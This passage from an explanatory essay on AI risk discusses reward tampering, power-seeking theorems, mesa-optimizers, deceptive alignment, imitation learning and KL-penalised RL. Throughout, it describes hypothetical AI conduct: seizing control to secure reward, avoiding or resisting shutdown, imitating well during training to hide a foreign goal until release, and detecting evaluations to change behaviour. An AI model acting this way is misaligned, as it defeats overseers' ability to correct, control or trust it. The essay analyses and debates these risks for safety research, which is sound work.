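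The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a winnable contest. In Cohen's view, using other AI systems as guards does not help if they also maximize reward. The strongest agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen doubts that a less advanced agent would cause a smaller version of the same disaster, because if it did anything that looked bad without first gaining control, people would shut it down and it would lose its future rewards. This makes the argument hard to test, since both Cohen and his critics would expect a weak agent to have a long record of good behaviour. The reward hacking already caught in current models suggests that some systems don't wait for a decisive opportunity, but those cases involve much shorter tasks than the one Cohen describes.

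### Power as a means to most goals

A theorem supports the more general idea that power is useful for many different goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define an agent's power in a given state as the reward it could obtain from there with the best policy, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for the length of the future. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3. According to the theorem, if the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of those that follow another, plus some extra ones, then keeping the larger range of options is optimal for most reward functions. For example, if there is one way to be shut down and two ways to carry on indefinitely,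 an agent that maximizes its average reward would avoid shutdown under about two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. The result requires finitely many states and actions, an exactly optimal policy, and an environment with the right symmetry. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this symmetry.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that designers could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. But the result still applies only to most goals in a set of possible ones, and as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, such theorems describe tendencies across goals, not facts about any particular agent. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and an accounting agent's reward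 could be in the minority that gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the theorems also fail to establish how much power an agent would seek. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that agents care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it to gain power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives more support to the idea that power is useful for many goals, but finds that the idea gives no prediction in many situations, because no option clearly offers the most power. According to the paper, the idea should predict behaviour better where an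 agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power. Cohen's argument is also about that situation, and nobody has observed an AI system in it.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Turner himself has become a leading critic of the step from optimal policies to trained ones. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming what the agent is after. In a simple form of RL, each action changes the network's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

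R · ∇ ln π(a|s),

where R is the reward and the second factor is the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s. Here reward sets the size of an adjustment. The network need not receive it as an input or contain any representation of it. If the office agent scores well after phoning a supplier, training strengthens whatever led it to phone, which might be a calculation about the score but might equally be a habit or a preference for settled accounts. Training can't strengthen tampering in an agent that never tries it.

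One of the Hear This Idea hosts raised a similar objection with Cohen, using the example of dog breeding. If a breeder repeatedly picks the best performer from each litter, the dogs may become very good at the task without learning that they are being selected. On this view, Cohen is wrong to assume that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about its reward and plan to maximize it.

Cohen replied that an agent placed in one new video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. Whether or not anyone calls that observation reward, it reaches the agent through physical equipment that the agent could interfere with. He also found it hard to believe that a system could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to. He would describe a program that simply "wants to win at chess" as having an enormous bias towards one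 hypothesis about reward, so in his terms, people who side with Turner are denying that the box and camera models are comparably plausible.

The host also brought up evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care directly about that. Cohen answered that evolution is slow, works only through real lives, and has had little time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. An RL algorithm with a model of the world could instead train a policy on imagined situations and correct a faulty shortcut before it failed in reality.

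Cohen's reply is most convincing for agents that have to discover new goals from feedback while they work. It is less convincing for a model that stops receiving rewards when training ends, since such a model can act on whatever habits it learned in training. Cohen expects such models to be of limited use for some tasks, but that prediction is about their usefulness and doesn't establish what they pursue.

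Thorstad does not discuss Cohen's six assumptions, but his argument also counts mainly against the claim that an agent would have no strong bias towards what its designers meant. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. Thorstad takes this as a sign that advanced systems need not read their instructions as crudely as the systems in older thought experiments do. But a model that imitates decent people would give the same answer, so the example offers little reassurance about a system whose abilities come mostly from maximizing reward.

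### Where competence comes from

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies possible future AI that works like the human brain, bases his case on this difference. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that a competent system's outputs need an explanation other than chance, because random outputs almost never add up to a skilful plan. For current language models, he says, 99 per cent of the explanation is that people would produce similar outputs in similar circumstances. For the brain-like systems he expects, 99 per cent is that each output belongs to a plan the system wants to carry out because of its present and past rewards.

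Byrnes illustrates the first figure with a hard mathematical proof, using numbers he admits are partly made up. An untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. That could rise to 1 in 1,000 after pre-training, 1 in 100 after RL from human or AI feedback, and 3 in 10 after RL with verifiable rewards. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training then accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement, a little less than he claims. The remaining 5 per cent turns a model that nearly always fails into a useful one. His example supports the idea that most of the ability comes from imitation, but RL can still greatly affect what the finished model does. Byrnes accepts that his estimate could become outdated as developers use more RL, and says concern about deception should then rise.

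He thinks the decent behaviour of language models has the same source as their competence. A person without social instincts who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but feels no urge to join in. In pre-training, however, seeing what a person wrote directly makes the model more likely to write the same thing. When people in internet text behave kindly, they usually aren't preparing a betrayal, so the model learns to be kind in the same way. A brain-like RL agent would learn only that kindness has certain effects on people, and that knowledge would be just as useful for manipulating them.

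Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) applies this to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. RL and planning algorithms are designed to find actions that achieve an objective by any available means. Byrnes argues that they tend to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He concludes that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and some other kind of AI will. If developers do make them superintelligent, he expects that the models will have to get that capability from choosing actions by their consequences, and that they will lose the imitation that made them decent.

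Byrnes describes a gradual version of the same process for models that combine both kinds of training. In his account, a pretrained model has some nice behaviour that would stay nice, some that would turn treacherous given the chance, and much behaviour that is neither. RL from human feedback removes much of the last group but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of nice behaviour, so their ratio stays the same. RL with verifiable rewards selects for success, which Byrnes expects to increase the treacherous share. He calls this picture oversimplified and bases it partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more. Nobody has measured these shares.

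### Whether imitation and consequences are the only options

Several commenters on the February essay asked why competence had to come from either imitation or the pursuit of consequences. Byrnes granted that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, though he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He added that if another promising general approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a fair reason to doubt that a third method is close, but it doesn't rule one out or show how a mixture of imitation and the pursuit of consequences would behave.

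One commenter proposed some routes, including having a human-like model reason at great length and then training it on its best work, or building large software systems around such models. Byrnes expected errors to accumulate in the first case. In the second, he thought the models would struggle with whole new fields that they knew only from their instructions and notes. He argued to another commenter that open-ended learning needs some standard of success to guide it, and that this standard would eventually outweigh what the model had learned from people. That commenter doubted that the standard would take over completely, because developers could keep training a model's character as it learned. The commenter added that people learn from many kinds of surprises and interpret them using values they already hold, which seems to be neither imitation nor a ruthless pursuit of goals.

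A further objection is that most people aren't ruthless, even though humans plan, pursue goals and build civilizations. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks that a comparable design for AI probably exists but that nobody knows what it is, and he is looking for it. He also believes that a superintelligence could care about how it achieves a result as well as the result itself, as people do when they sincerely want to be good friends. His position is therefore less sweeping than the essay's title suggests, because he thinks a planner can be decent if its designers find a way to make it so, but that training on consequences won't supply the decency a language model gets from imitating people.

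Byrnes also says he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pre-training, trained a model only by RL with verifiable rewards, and got one that wasn't ruthless.

### How much room training leaves

The LessWrong contributor porby thinks that "RL" is the wrong thing to worry about. Porby imagines training a two-legged robot in simulation to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east, either with a reward only at the summit or with feedback on the placement of every toe. If training with only the summit reward somehow succeeded, the robot might not walk at all, but instead exploit a flaw in the simulated physics to launch itself across the map. Feedback on every toe leaves the robot little freedom and should produce something much closer to an ordinary walk. Both methods are RL, and a developer could even design RL rewards that change a model in the same way as training on labelled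 examples.

On this account, the important factor is how far the optimizer (the process that searches for a successful policy) can stray from what the designers intended. It has less freedom to stray when learning from a fixed set of recorded data than when learning from the agent's own fresh attempts. But more freedom also makes training harder. If reaching the summit required the right choice at each of 100 forks with two paths, a robot choosing at random would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Porby therefore thinks that practical RL always depends on a lot of guidance, such as frequent rewards, a well-structured environment or a model that already understands the world. That guidance also makes the result of training easier to predict. For Cohen's argument, this is a reason to doubt that the intended and unintended hypotheses about reward would start out comparably plausible.

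Byrnes answered with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. He argued that training can have enough structure to work and still leave enough freedom to find solutions that the programmers never imagined. Someone who reads MuZero's source code can predict that it will choose chess strategies that tend to win, but not what those strategies will be. Byrnes also objected that porby's claim that training with rare rewards is difficult clearly applies only to known techniques. Better methods might learn an open-ended model of the world and create their own intermediate rewards, without a designer's guidance.

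Porby largely agreed about MuZero's strategies, and accepted that a similar system in a more general environment would be more worrying than the light RL that developers apply to chatbots. But the rules of chess still constrain MuZero heavily, and porby saw no danger that training on the game would turn it into a general superintelligence that maximizes paperclips. Both would therefore expect the risk to grow if developers moved such a planner from a board game to an open-ended job in the world. They differ mainly on how much guidance its training would still need, and on how well that guidance would let people predict its behavior.

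## The case that imitation is not safe by itself

Training a network to imitate people doesn't determine how the network computes its predictions. To predict how an experienced clerk will handle next year's suppliers, a network may need to predict the clerk's plan, which it could do by planning itself. Some critics of imitation therefore expect imitators to develop internal planners. Others are willing to assume that an imitator does only what people do, but object that people are not safe to copy.

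Cohen and Hutter think a takeover would be an obviously bad imitation of any human, and they reply to six arguments of the first kind. They restate all six in their own words, and some of the restatements make a different claim from the original.

### Optimizers that training finds

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A system's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters (the adjustable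 numbers in a network) that give a low loss. Sometimes the network it finds is also an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, and they call its objective a mesa-objective.

The mesa-objective comes from training, not from a programmer. Training keeps an objective that gave good results on the training data, and several objectives may have done so. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and trained only in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully head for a red object instead of the door. In the office, ten years of records might fit both "do what the clerk would do" and "get the accounts settled by any means available". These two objectives could lead to different actions when the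 program receives a power that the clerk never had, such as permission to move money between the company's accounts.

Cohen and Hutter object that the paper's examples all concern RL, and that examples from one algorithm can't support a conclusion about another. Hubinger and colleagues do write in a footnote that optimization might in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system, but they also say that researchers understand the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers very poorly. A critic of imitation therefore needs a reason to expect a mesa-optimizer from imitation in particular.

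### Learning to plan from people who plan

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, offered such a reason in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). If a flexible model that favours simple explanations learns to imitate human decisions, it should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. The approximation probably won't be exact, so the model might contain a planner whose aims differ from the person's, and that planner could seek power to achieve its aims. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited number of steps, and the AI infers a version of the same process without the limit. An AI that imitated the clerk this way would plan for all future years, although the clerk cares only about this year's accounts.

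Krueger qualified this argument, noting that an imitator's mistakes may be fairly harmless and that developers could restrict the set of models to keep planners out. He also noted that an imitator may learn a very different solution from the person it imitates if that person acts on information the imitator lacks.

In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, the imitator adopts the idea "accomplish X optimally" because it is often simpler than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to explain its whole dataset, and the hypothesis that people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few is oddly complicated. They add that no one has ever behaved optimally in the sense the argument needs, which involves taking over the world to be sure of success. Even a person who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from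 such a planner.

The data could quickly remove a wrong hypothesis. Suppose a description of the unlimited planner is 20 bits shorter than an accurate description of the clerk, and a Bayesian learner halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit. The unlimited planner then starts with odds of about a million to one in its favour. If it gives each of the clerk's decisions half the probability that the accurate description does, the odds are even after 20 decisions and about a million to one against it after 40, and ten years of records contain far more decisions than that.

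However, only decisions on which the hypotheses disagree count. A superhuman planner doing the clerk's job would have disagreed with the clerk constantly. A planner of ordinary human skill with a slightly longer horizon might disagree only a few times a year, so it could keep some weight for a long time. The reply therefore works well against superhuman planning, which Krueger later said was his real concern. It is less effective at excluding a human-like planner with slightly wrong aims, though such a planner is much less frightening.

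Krueger later called the argument that the data would rule out superhuman planners "a very good argument", but said he was still deciding how conclusive he found it. His remaining doubt was about neural networks, which don't weigh a list of hypotheses. He suspected that a network often learns something suddenly and refines it afterwards. It might learn to plan first and only later learn the limits, shortcuts and restrictions in the person's planning, and it would be dangerous in between.

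During behaviour cloning the network only predicts recorded decisions, so a crude planner that exists for part of a training run can't pay a bill or email anyone. The planner would matter if developers released the network too early, or if training never refined its behaviour in some rare kind of situation. It would also matter if it could use its outputs during training to keep itself from being refined, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues raise.

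### Planning how to think

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that even a superintelligence that only answers questions would need goals. Supporters of such an oracle thought it would need none. Yudkowsky replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn, choose efficient ways of solving problems and pick one answer out of all possible answers. He also assumed that it would improve its own source code. All this takes powerful optimization, which he thought dangerous in anything that doesn't share human values, even if its only goal is to answer questions. He thought building a safe oracle would be a big problem of its own, but did not claim it was impossible.

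Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitators. They argue that predicting a person very well sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention. The part of the network that makes those decisions has accuracy as its goal, and because most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity, it tries to gain that control.

Cohen and Hutter briefly note that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, but they focus on a different reply. The planner that directs attention needs a model of what its choices do. A narrow model covers only the computation that produces the prediction, while a wide model also covers how those choices might change a particular computer on Earth, and through it everything else. Both fit the past equally well, because no choice has ever had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation ended. They argue that the narrow model is much simpler, so the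 planner will give the wide one little weight. A choice could in principle affect the outside world through a hardware flaw, but engineers work hard to prevent such leaks, and a planner whose model leaves out outside effects has no reason to search for one.

A critic could answer that the imitator already needs to understand Earth to predict people, and that Earth includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter respond that to choose between actions, a planner has to know not only what the computer did but also what would have happened if the planner had acted differently. This requires an extra connection between the planner's options and the state of the machine.

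This is compatible with Cohen's argument about the box and the camera, in which an RL agent that understands cameras can easily consider the hypothesis that its reward depends on one. That agent's actions visibly affect the world at every step, so it has the extra connection from the start. But we can only guess how much more complex the wide model is, and a hypothesis that fits the data equally well never disappears entirely. I think Cohen and Hutter's brief remark about the short-term goal is more important than they suggest.

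A planner that optimizes only the current prediction gains nothing from controlling humanity unless it can do so before it finishes computing that prediction, which usually takes well under a second.

Yudkowsky's original also assumes abilities that an ordinary imitator lacks. A network trained on a fixed set of recordings doesn't choose its data or rewrite its code. The reply is weaker if developers keep retraining the office program on records that its own emails helped to produce. Its outputs then affect the data used to score its later predictions, and a supplier who receives the same stiff letter every month may become easier to predict. To prevent this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that training depend only on a fixed dataset and the starting assumptions, so that the effects of a released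 prediction never feed back into training.

### Planning inside a simulation

Yudkowsky made a more direct argument about imitators in a 2023 tweet, which Cohen and Hutter quote in their reference list. He wrote that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning has the ability to do these things somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, the routine that does the reasoning then discovers that controlling people would serve its ends, and takes control.

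They accept that the ability exists but deny that it leads to a takeover. They argue that people's means-end reasoning is decent but a bit lazy, so an imitator doesn't need a routine that would commandeer every available resource. They also point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the imitator simulates the clerk working out how to recover an overdue debt. The routine may return a plan to email the debtor, wait a week and call a lawyer, but producing that plan only writes numbers to the computer's memory and doesn't send the email. To act on the world directly, the routine would have to choose which numbers to write by modelling the real consequences of writing them, and imitating the clerk never requires that.

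This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an ability to plan is already a motive. But it assumes that the planner is one component and that the rest of the network decides what to do with its results. Hubinger and colleagues warn against reading their term "mesa-optimizer" this way. They define it as a network that carries out some optimization process, not a "subagent" that emerges inside the network. If the whole network is the planner, its output is the action, and no other component decides whether to carry it out. Connecting the network to an email account would then complete the last step. In that case Cohen and Hutter have to rely on their other point, that training on human decisions selects for human planning.

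### False beliefs about where the data come from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a stranger possibility in 2016, which he thinks could be correct but is not likely. A good predictor has to give weight to many models of the world. In some of them, as Cohen and Hutter retell it, intelligent beings outside our world have broadcast the data in case a predictor is simulating them. The beings imitate people faithfully until the predictor relies on them, then insert well-timed "mistakes" that give them influence here. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds. A model that selects our world from the same range without including the beings, they argue, would be shorter and predict the same data. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.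 Their reply is persuasive if the range of worlds is easy to describe without mentioning what the beings want. Nobody has calculated the lengths of the two descriptions, and the argument is about an idealized predictor, so it is weak evidence about how a trained network would behave.

In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a text imitator mistakes its recent outputs for the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story as it expects it to go, which ends badly for humanity. Branwen thought this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would adopt this belief unless somebody started such a story on purpose, as the makers of a program called ChaosGPT did. Even then, they argue, it would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the world, so the most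 likely result is a vague account of a victory in a fictional world. Their argument seems right about extinction but is weaker for smaller harms. Human authors do know how to write a convincing fraudulent invoice, and an imitator with an email account could send one while playing a villain in a story.

### A planner that waits for training to end

Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. In an imitator, this would mean that a planner inside the network has a goal other than good imitation. The planner would predict that training changes its parameters when it imitates badly, so it would imitate well throughout training to preserve its goal, then act on that goal once developers released the network. Its training record would look the same as an honest imitator's,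 so developers could not tell the two apart from that record alone.

Cohen and Hutter first argue that this planner must believe that it is a program on a machine on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that it will later act in the outside world. A planner that exists because it helps with predictions needs none of these beliefs. It can treat the world as ending when the current computation ends. It doesn't even need a concept of itself, since it can compare the consequences of actions without identifying itself with any object. On this view, the planner Hubinger and colleagues describe is more complicated than they suggest, so training is less likely to find it.

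That is a reasonable argument about what training favours. Its weakness is that language models learn from text that includes a lot about how developers train and release such models. Cohen and Hutter would insist that a model can know these facts without using them to choose outputs. But Bengio and colleagues cite recent evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Although they cite it for AI systems generally and not for pure imitators, this evidence makes it harder to assume that a network would have no use for a representation of its own situation.

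Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that a deceptive network's planner would have almost nothing to do during training. The network must contain something that computes what a human would do, because that is what it outputs during training, and the planner only has to approve the result. They expect training to replace the planner with a constant "yes", or to put its parameters to better use in spotting exceptions. Because approving is its only acceptable choice, the planner also can't steer how training changes its parameters.

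A simplified network helps to test this. Let h be the probability that the human imitation gives to the recorded action, s the probability that the planner's preferred behaviour gives to it, and g the planner's degree of approval, between 0 and 1. The output is

g · h + (1 − g) · s.

If g comes from the usual S-shaped function, the change that training makes to the planner's parameters contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. Training therefore barely changes a planner that approves very firmly, even if the planner has no strategy for avoiding change. This counts against the claim that the changes are highly unlikely to be near zero. However, developers often shrink all parameters slightly at every step of training. Any elaborate computation behind the approval would then gradually disappear unless something maintained it, and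 a simple constant could keep g close to 1 just as well. The simplified network thus supports Cohen and Hutter's conclusion under some training methods but not others.

Cohen and Hutter concede something similar. They say their argument "is not a knockdown argument" and depends on the architecture of the network. If a network uses the same parameters in several places, the planner and the imitator may overlap. Any parameters that belong only to the planner would still be at risk. For the case where the planner lies entirely within the imitator, they draw a comparison with a network trained to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. When the developer stops training it on recordings, its ability to name artists fades as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They expect the ability to decide whether to imitate to fade in the same way when the decision is always yes.

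The comparison is imperfect, because imitation still uses most of the abilities a deceptive planner would need. An imitator must be able to plan to predict a clerk who plans, and it needs a model of deception to predict a fraudster. Only the foreign goal and the decision to hide it would go unused, and these might take up few parameters. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to expect such a goal to decay, but they don't estimate how quickly, so their argument doesn't show that it would be gone before release.

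### Planning found in small language models

Experiments can at least establish whether imitators plan ahead over short stretches of text. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, both in its base version and after further training to follow instructions. They wanted to distinguish planning, in which the model chooses a later word in advance and writes towards it, from improvising one token at a time.

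The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can often link to particular words or ideas. To count as planning, a feature had to pass two tests. First, it had to point to a token that the model would write later. Second, suppressing the feature early on had to change the next token and at least one token after it, and remove the later token from the output. If suppressing the feature mattered only just before the later token, the researchers called it improvisation.

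Earlier work by Jack Lindsey and others had found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When asked to follow a line ending in "grab it", the model represented the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" before it began its own line. It normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it ended it with "habit". The instruction-tuned Gemma also found a rhyme for the same line, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had chosen the rhyme in advance.

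The researchers did find planning when Gemma wrote code. They studied the instruction-tuned model on 60 short programming problems it could solve. In one, Gemma had to sort pairs by their second element, and a feature for the "1" that picks out that element was active eight tokens before Gemma wrote it. Without that feature, Gemma closed a bracket early and the program failed its test. In another, Gemma used a formula containing the factor (n + 2). A feature for the 2 was already active at the word "find", about 160 tokens before the formula's opening bracket, and suppressing it led Gemma to a different, incorrect method. Gemma switched between planning and improvising even on similar problems.

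The base model planned too, but less well. It solved the problems that called only for improvisation, and 54 per cent of the 13 that involved planning. With so few problems, its true success rate on planning could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. The instruction-tuned model solved all 13, but the researchers had chosen those problems because it could solve them. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refined a planning ability the base model already had.

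This supports Krueger's premise that imitating people who plan can teach a network to plan, but it gives much less support to his conclusion. The tests detect a later token that shapes the tokens before it. They don't check for a search through alternatives or for an objective, both of which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. A programmer also knows where a line of code is heading before finishing it, so planning to write a "1" eight tokens later is part of a good imitation and involves no aim beyond writing the program.

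### Whether people are safe to copy

Even if no foreign planner ever appears and the imitator does what a person would do, its safety depends largely on which humans are safe, and in what circumstances. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says imitation has many of the safety benefits of prediction because the imitator would only be trying to produce outputs from safe humans.

One reader of Cohen and Hutter's paper accepted their conclusion but thought their main argument was weak. The reader pointed out that the obvious reason nobody has ever controlled humanity is that nobody has been able to, so history contains no data on who would do it if they could. The reader thought imitators were probably safe because they would lack godlike powers, rather than because they would have good motives.

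Vasco Grilo, who had shared Cohen and Hutter's paper online in April 2024, answered that few people want the kind of power that leads to world domination. Someone who receives $10 million has little wish to gamble it for a chance at $10 trillion, and would do better to put it in an investment fund. A good imitator would share that attitude. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it very fast would depart from human behaviour. Grilo expected many imitators to exist at once, which would make it hard for any one to get far ahead. He added that people who seek power often want praise, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them.

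The reader replied that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it quickly, and would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Neither of them had survey evidence. History fits both accounts about equally well, since people don't take over the world if they are either unable or unwilling to.

Their disagreement matters more for tyranny than for extinction. Both thought most people probably would not want everyone dead, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is only about extinction. But if even 1 per cent of people would seize great power when they could, about 100 of 10,000 copies of a model, each imitating a different randomly chosen person, would be willing to do so. Copies of a single clerk would all share that clerk's character, so the developer's choice of clerk could reduce the risk or greatly increase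 it. The choice is difficult because a clerk's conduct in an ordinary office is little guide to how he or she would use far more power.

### Human drives and a different kind of predictor

An imitator could pick up more from people than a desire for power. Bengio and colleagues argue that language models trained on human text may learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation, in ways that nobody specified or controls. People write about fearing death, resisting dismissal and protecting their reputations. A model that faithfully imitates such a person might object to being switched off, even without calculating how the shutdown would affect its reward. Bengio and colleagues call this plausible but do not measure it in a base model. They think RL from human feedback makes the problem worse because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them.

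This view is consistent with Cohen's earlier one, because an imitator could resist shutdown as a frightened employee might without coming close to exterminating humanity. But a company would want to rule out such resistance before giving a program access to its accounts, and an imitator could resist shutdown while staying within ordinary human behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that learns about people without learning to imitate them. Suppose the clerk once wrote, "This supplier is honest." An ordinary language model learns to produce that sentence in similar circumstances. The proposed predictor would instead receive a record of the clerk making this claim on a certain date, and would estimate the probability that the supplier is honest. It would likewise treat a statement such as "I don't want to be replaced" as evidence about its author, to be explained like any other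 fact. It would answer questions about what people want without writing as if it wanted the same things.

Bengio and colleagues also try to prove that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause the kind of harm they consider, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would reward this. If a disaster required 40 errors in the same direction, each with an independent chance of one half, the probability would be about one in a trillion. But a drive learned from people could cause all 40 errors at once, in which case they would not be independent and this calculation would not apply. The proposal therefore depends on separating what people say from what is true before training begins. Bengio and colleagues set out the requirements for that step but do not supply an algorithm, and their safety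 result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

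## Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator: what the theory says

Developers who penalize RL for moving away from an imitator hope to keep the imitator's limits. Ideally, the company would get a program that achieves better results than the clerk but still does only the sort of things the clerk does. The theory supports only part of this hope, because a penalty measured in nats permits large changes in behavior and the imitator only approximates the clerk.

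### Reward as evidence

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a textbook on RL from human feedback, gives the standard objective. The developer maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where x is a complete output, r(x) is its reward, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the imitator and β is the weight of the penalty. This direction of the divergence punishes the program for doing things the imitator would not do.

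Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the policy with the highest penalized reward has a simple form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Two outputs with the same reward keep their relative odds, and an output the imitator would never produce stays impossible. The formula is Bayes' rule, with the imitator as the prior and the reward as the evidence. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out, a weak penalty treats that evidence as nearly absolute truth, while a strong one makes the update modest.

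Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. A program trained to maximize a reward for polite letters would write the same letter every time, even if the reward measured politeness perfectly. Korbak and colleagues cite milder cases from translation, summarization and other tasks, in which RL made a model's text less fluent and less varied. They conclude that the method succeeds more because of the penalty than because of the maximizing, and that RL may be the wrong way to think about fine-tuning language models.

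On this reading, RL only reweights things the imitator might have done anyway, but the reweighting can be drastic. Suppose that once in 10,000 times the imitator pays a doubtful invoice without checking it, that doing so earns 1 more unit of reward than anything else, and that β is 0.1. The factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the probability rises to about 69 per cent. With β at 0.2 it would be 1.5 per cent, and with β at 0.05 it would be over 99.99 per cent. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

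The length of the task also matters. If the reward for a complete output always lies between 0 and R, no output can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, an event with a base probability of one in a billion stays below 1 in 45,000. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same optimum for an agent's whole run, where r is the reward for the run. If an agent can earn up to 1 unit at each of 100 steps, R is 100 and the factor can reach e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. A penalty that restrains a program on a short task may therefore do very little on a long one, unless the developer also raises β.

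### What a budget of 10 nats allows

A developer can avoid this problem by fixing a KL budget for the whole episode. Suppose an event has probability q under the reference policy and p under the trained one. A budget of K nats then guarantees that

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K.

An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 10 nats can raise the probability of an event from one in a billion to about 52 per cent. Making the event certain would take 20.7 nats, so a little under half that divergence is enough to make it happen about half the time. The agent has a strong incentive to do this if the event brings most of the available reward.

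Keeping the probability of the event below 1 per cent would require a budget of about 0.15 nats for the entire episode. With that budget, the agent could turn one fifty-fifty choice into a 77 per cent preference, but would then have to imitate for the rest of the episode. A budget small enough to make rare disasters unlikely therefore leaves the agent little room to improve on the imitator.

A KL budget rules out anything that has zero probability under the reference policy, but some other limits don't. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability of any event. If that limit is five percentage points, the agent can add all five to the probability of the highest-scoring course of action, even if the clerk would never consider it. They prove that under such a limit only reward-maximizing actions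 become more likely, even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter method called quantilization. As an example of what she wanted to prevent, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a program that is set to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the method for human demonstrations. A quantilizer ranks the demonstrations by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the best tenth if q is 0.1.

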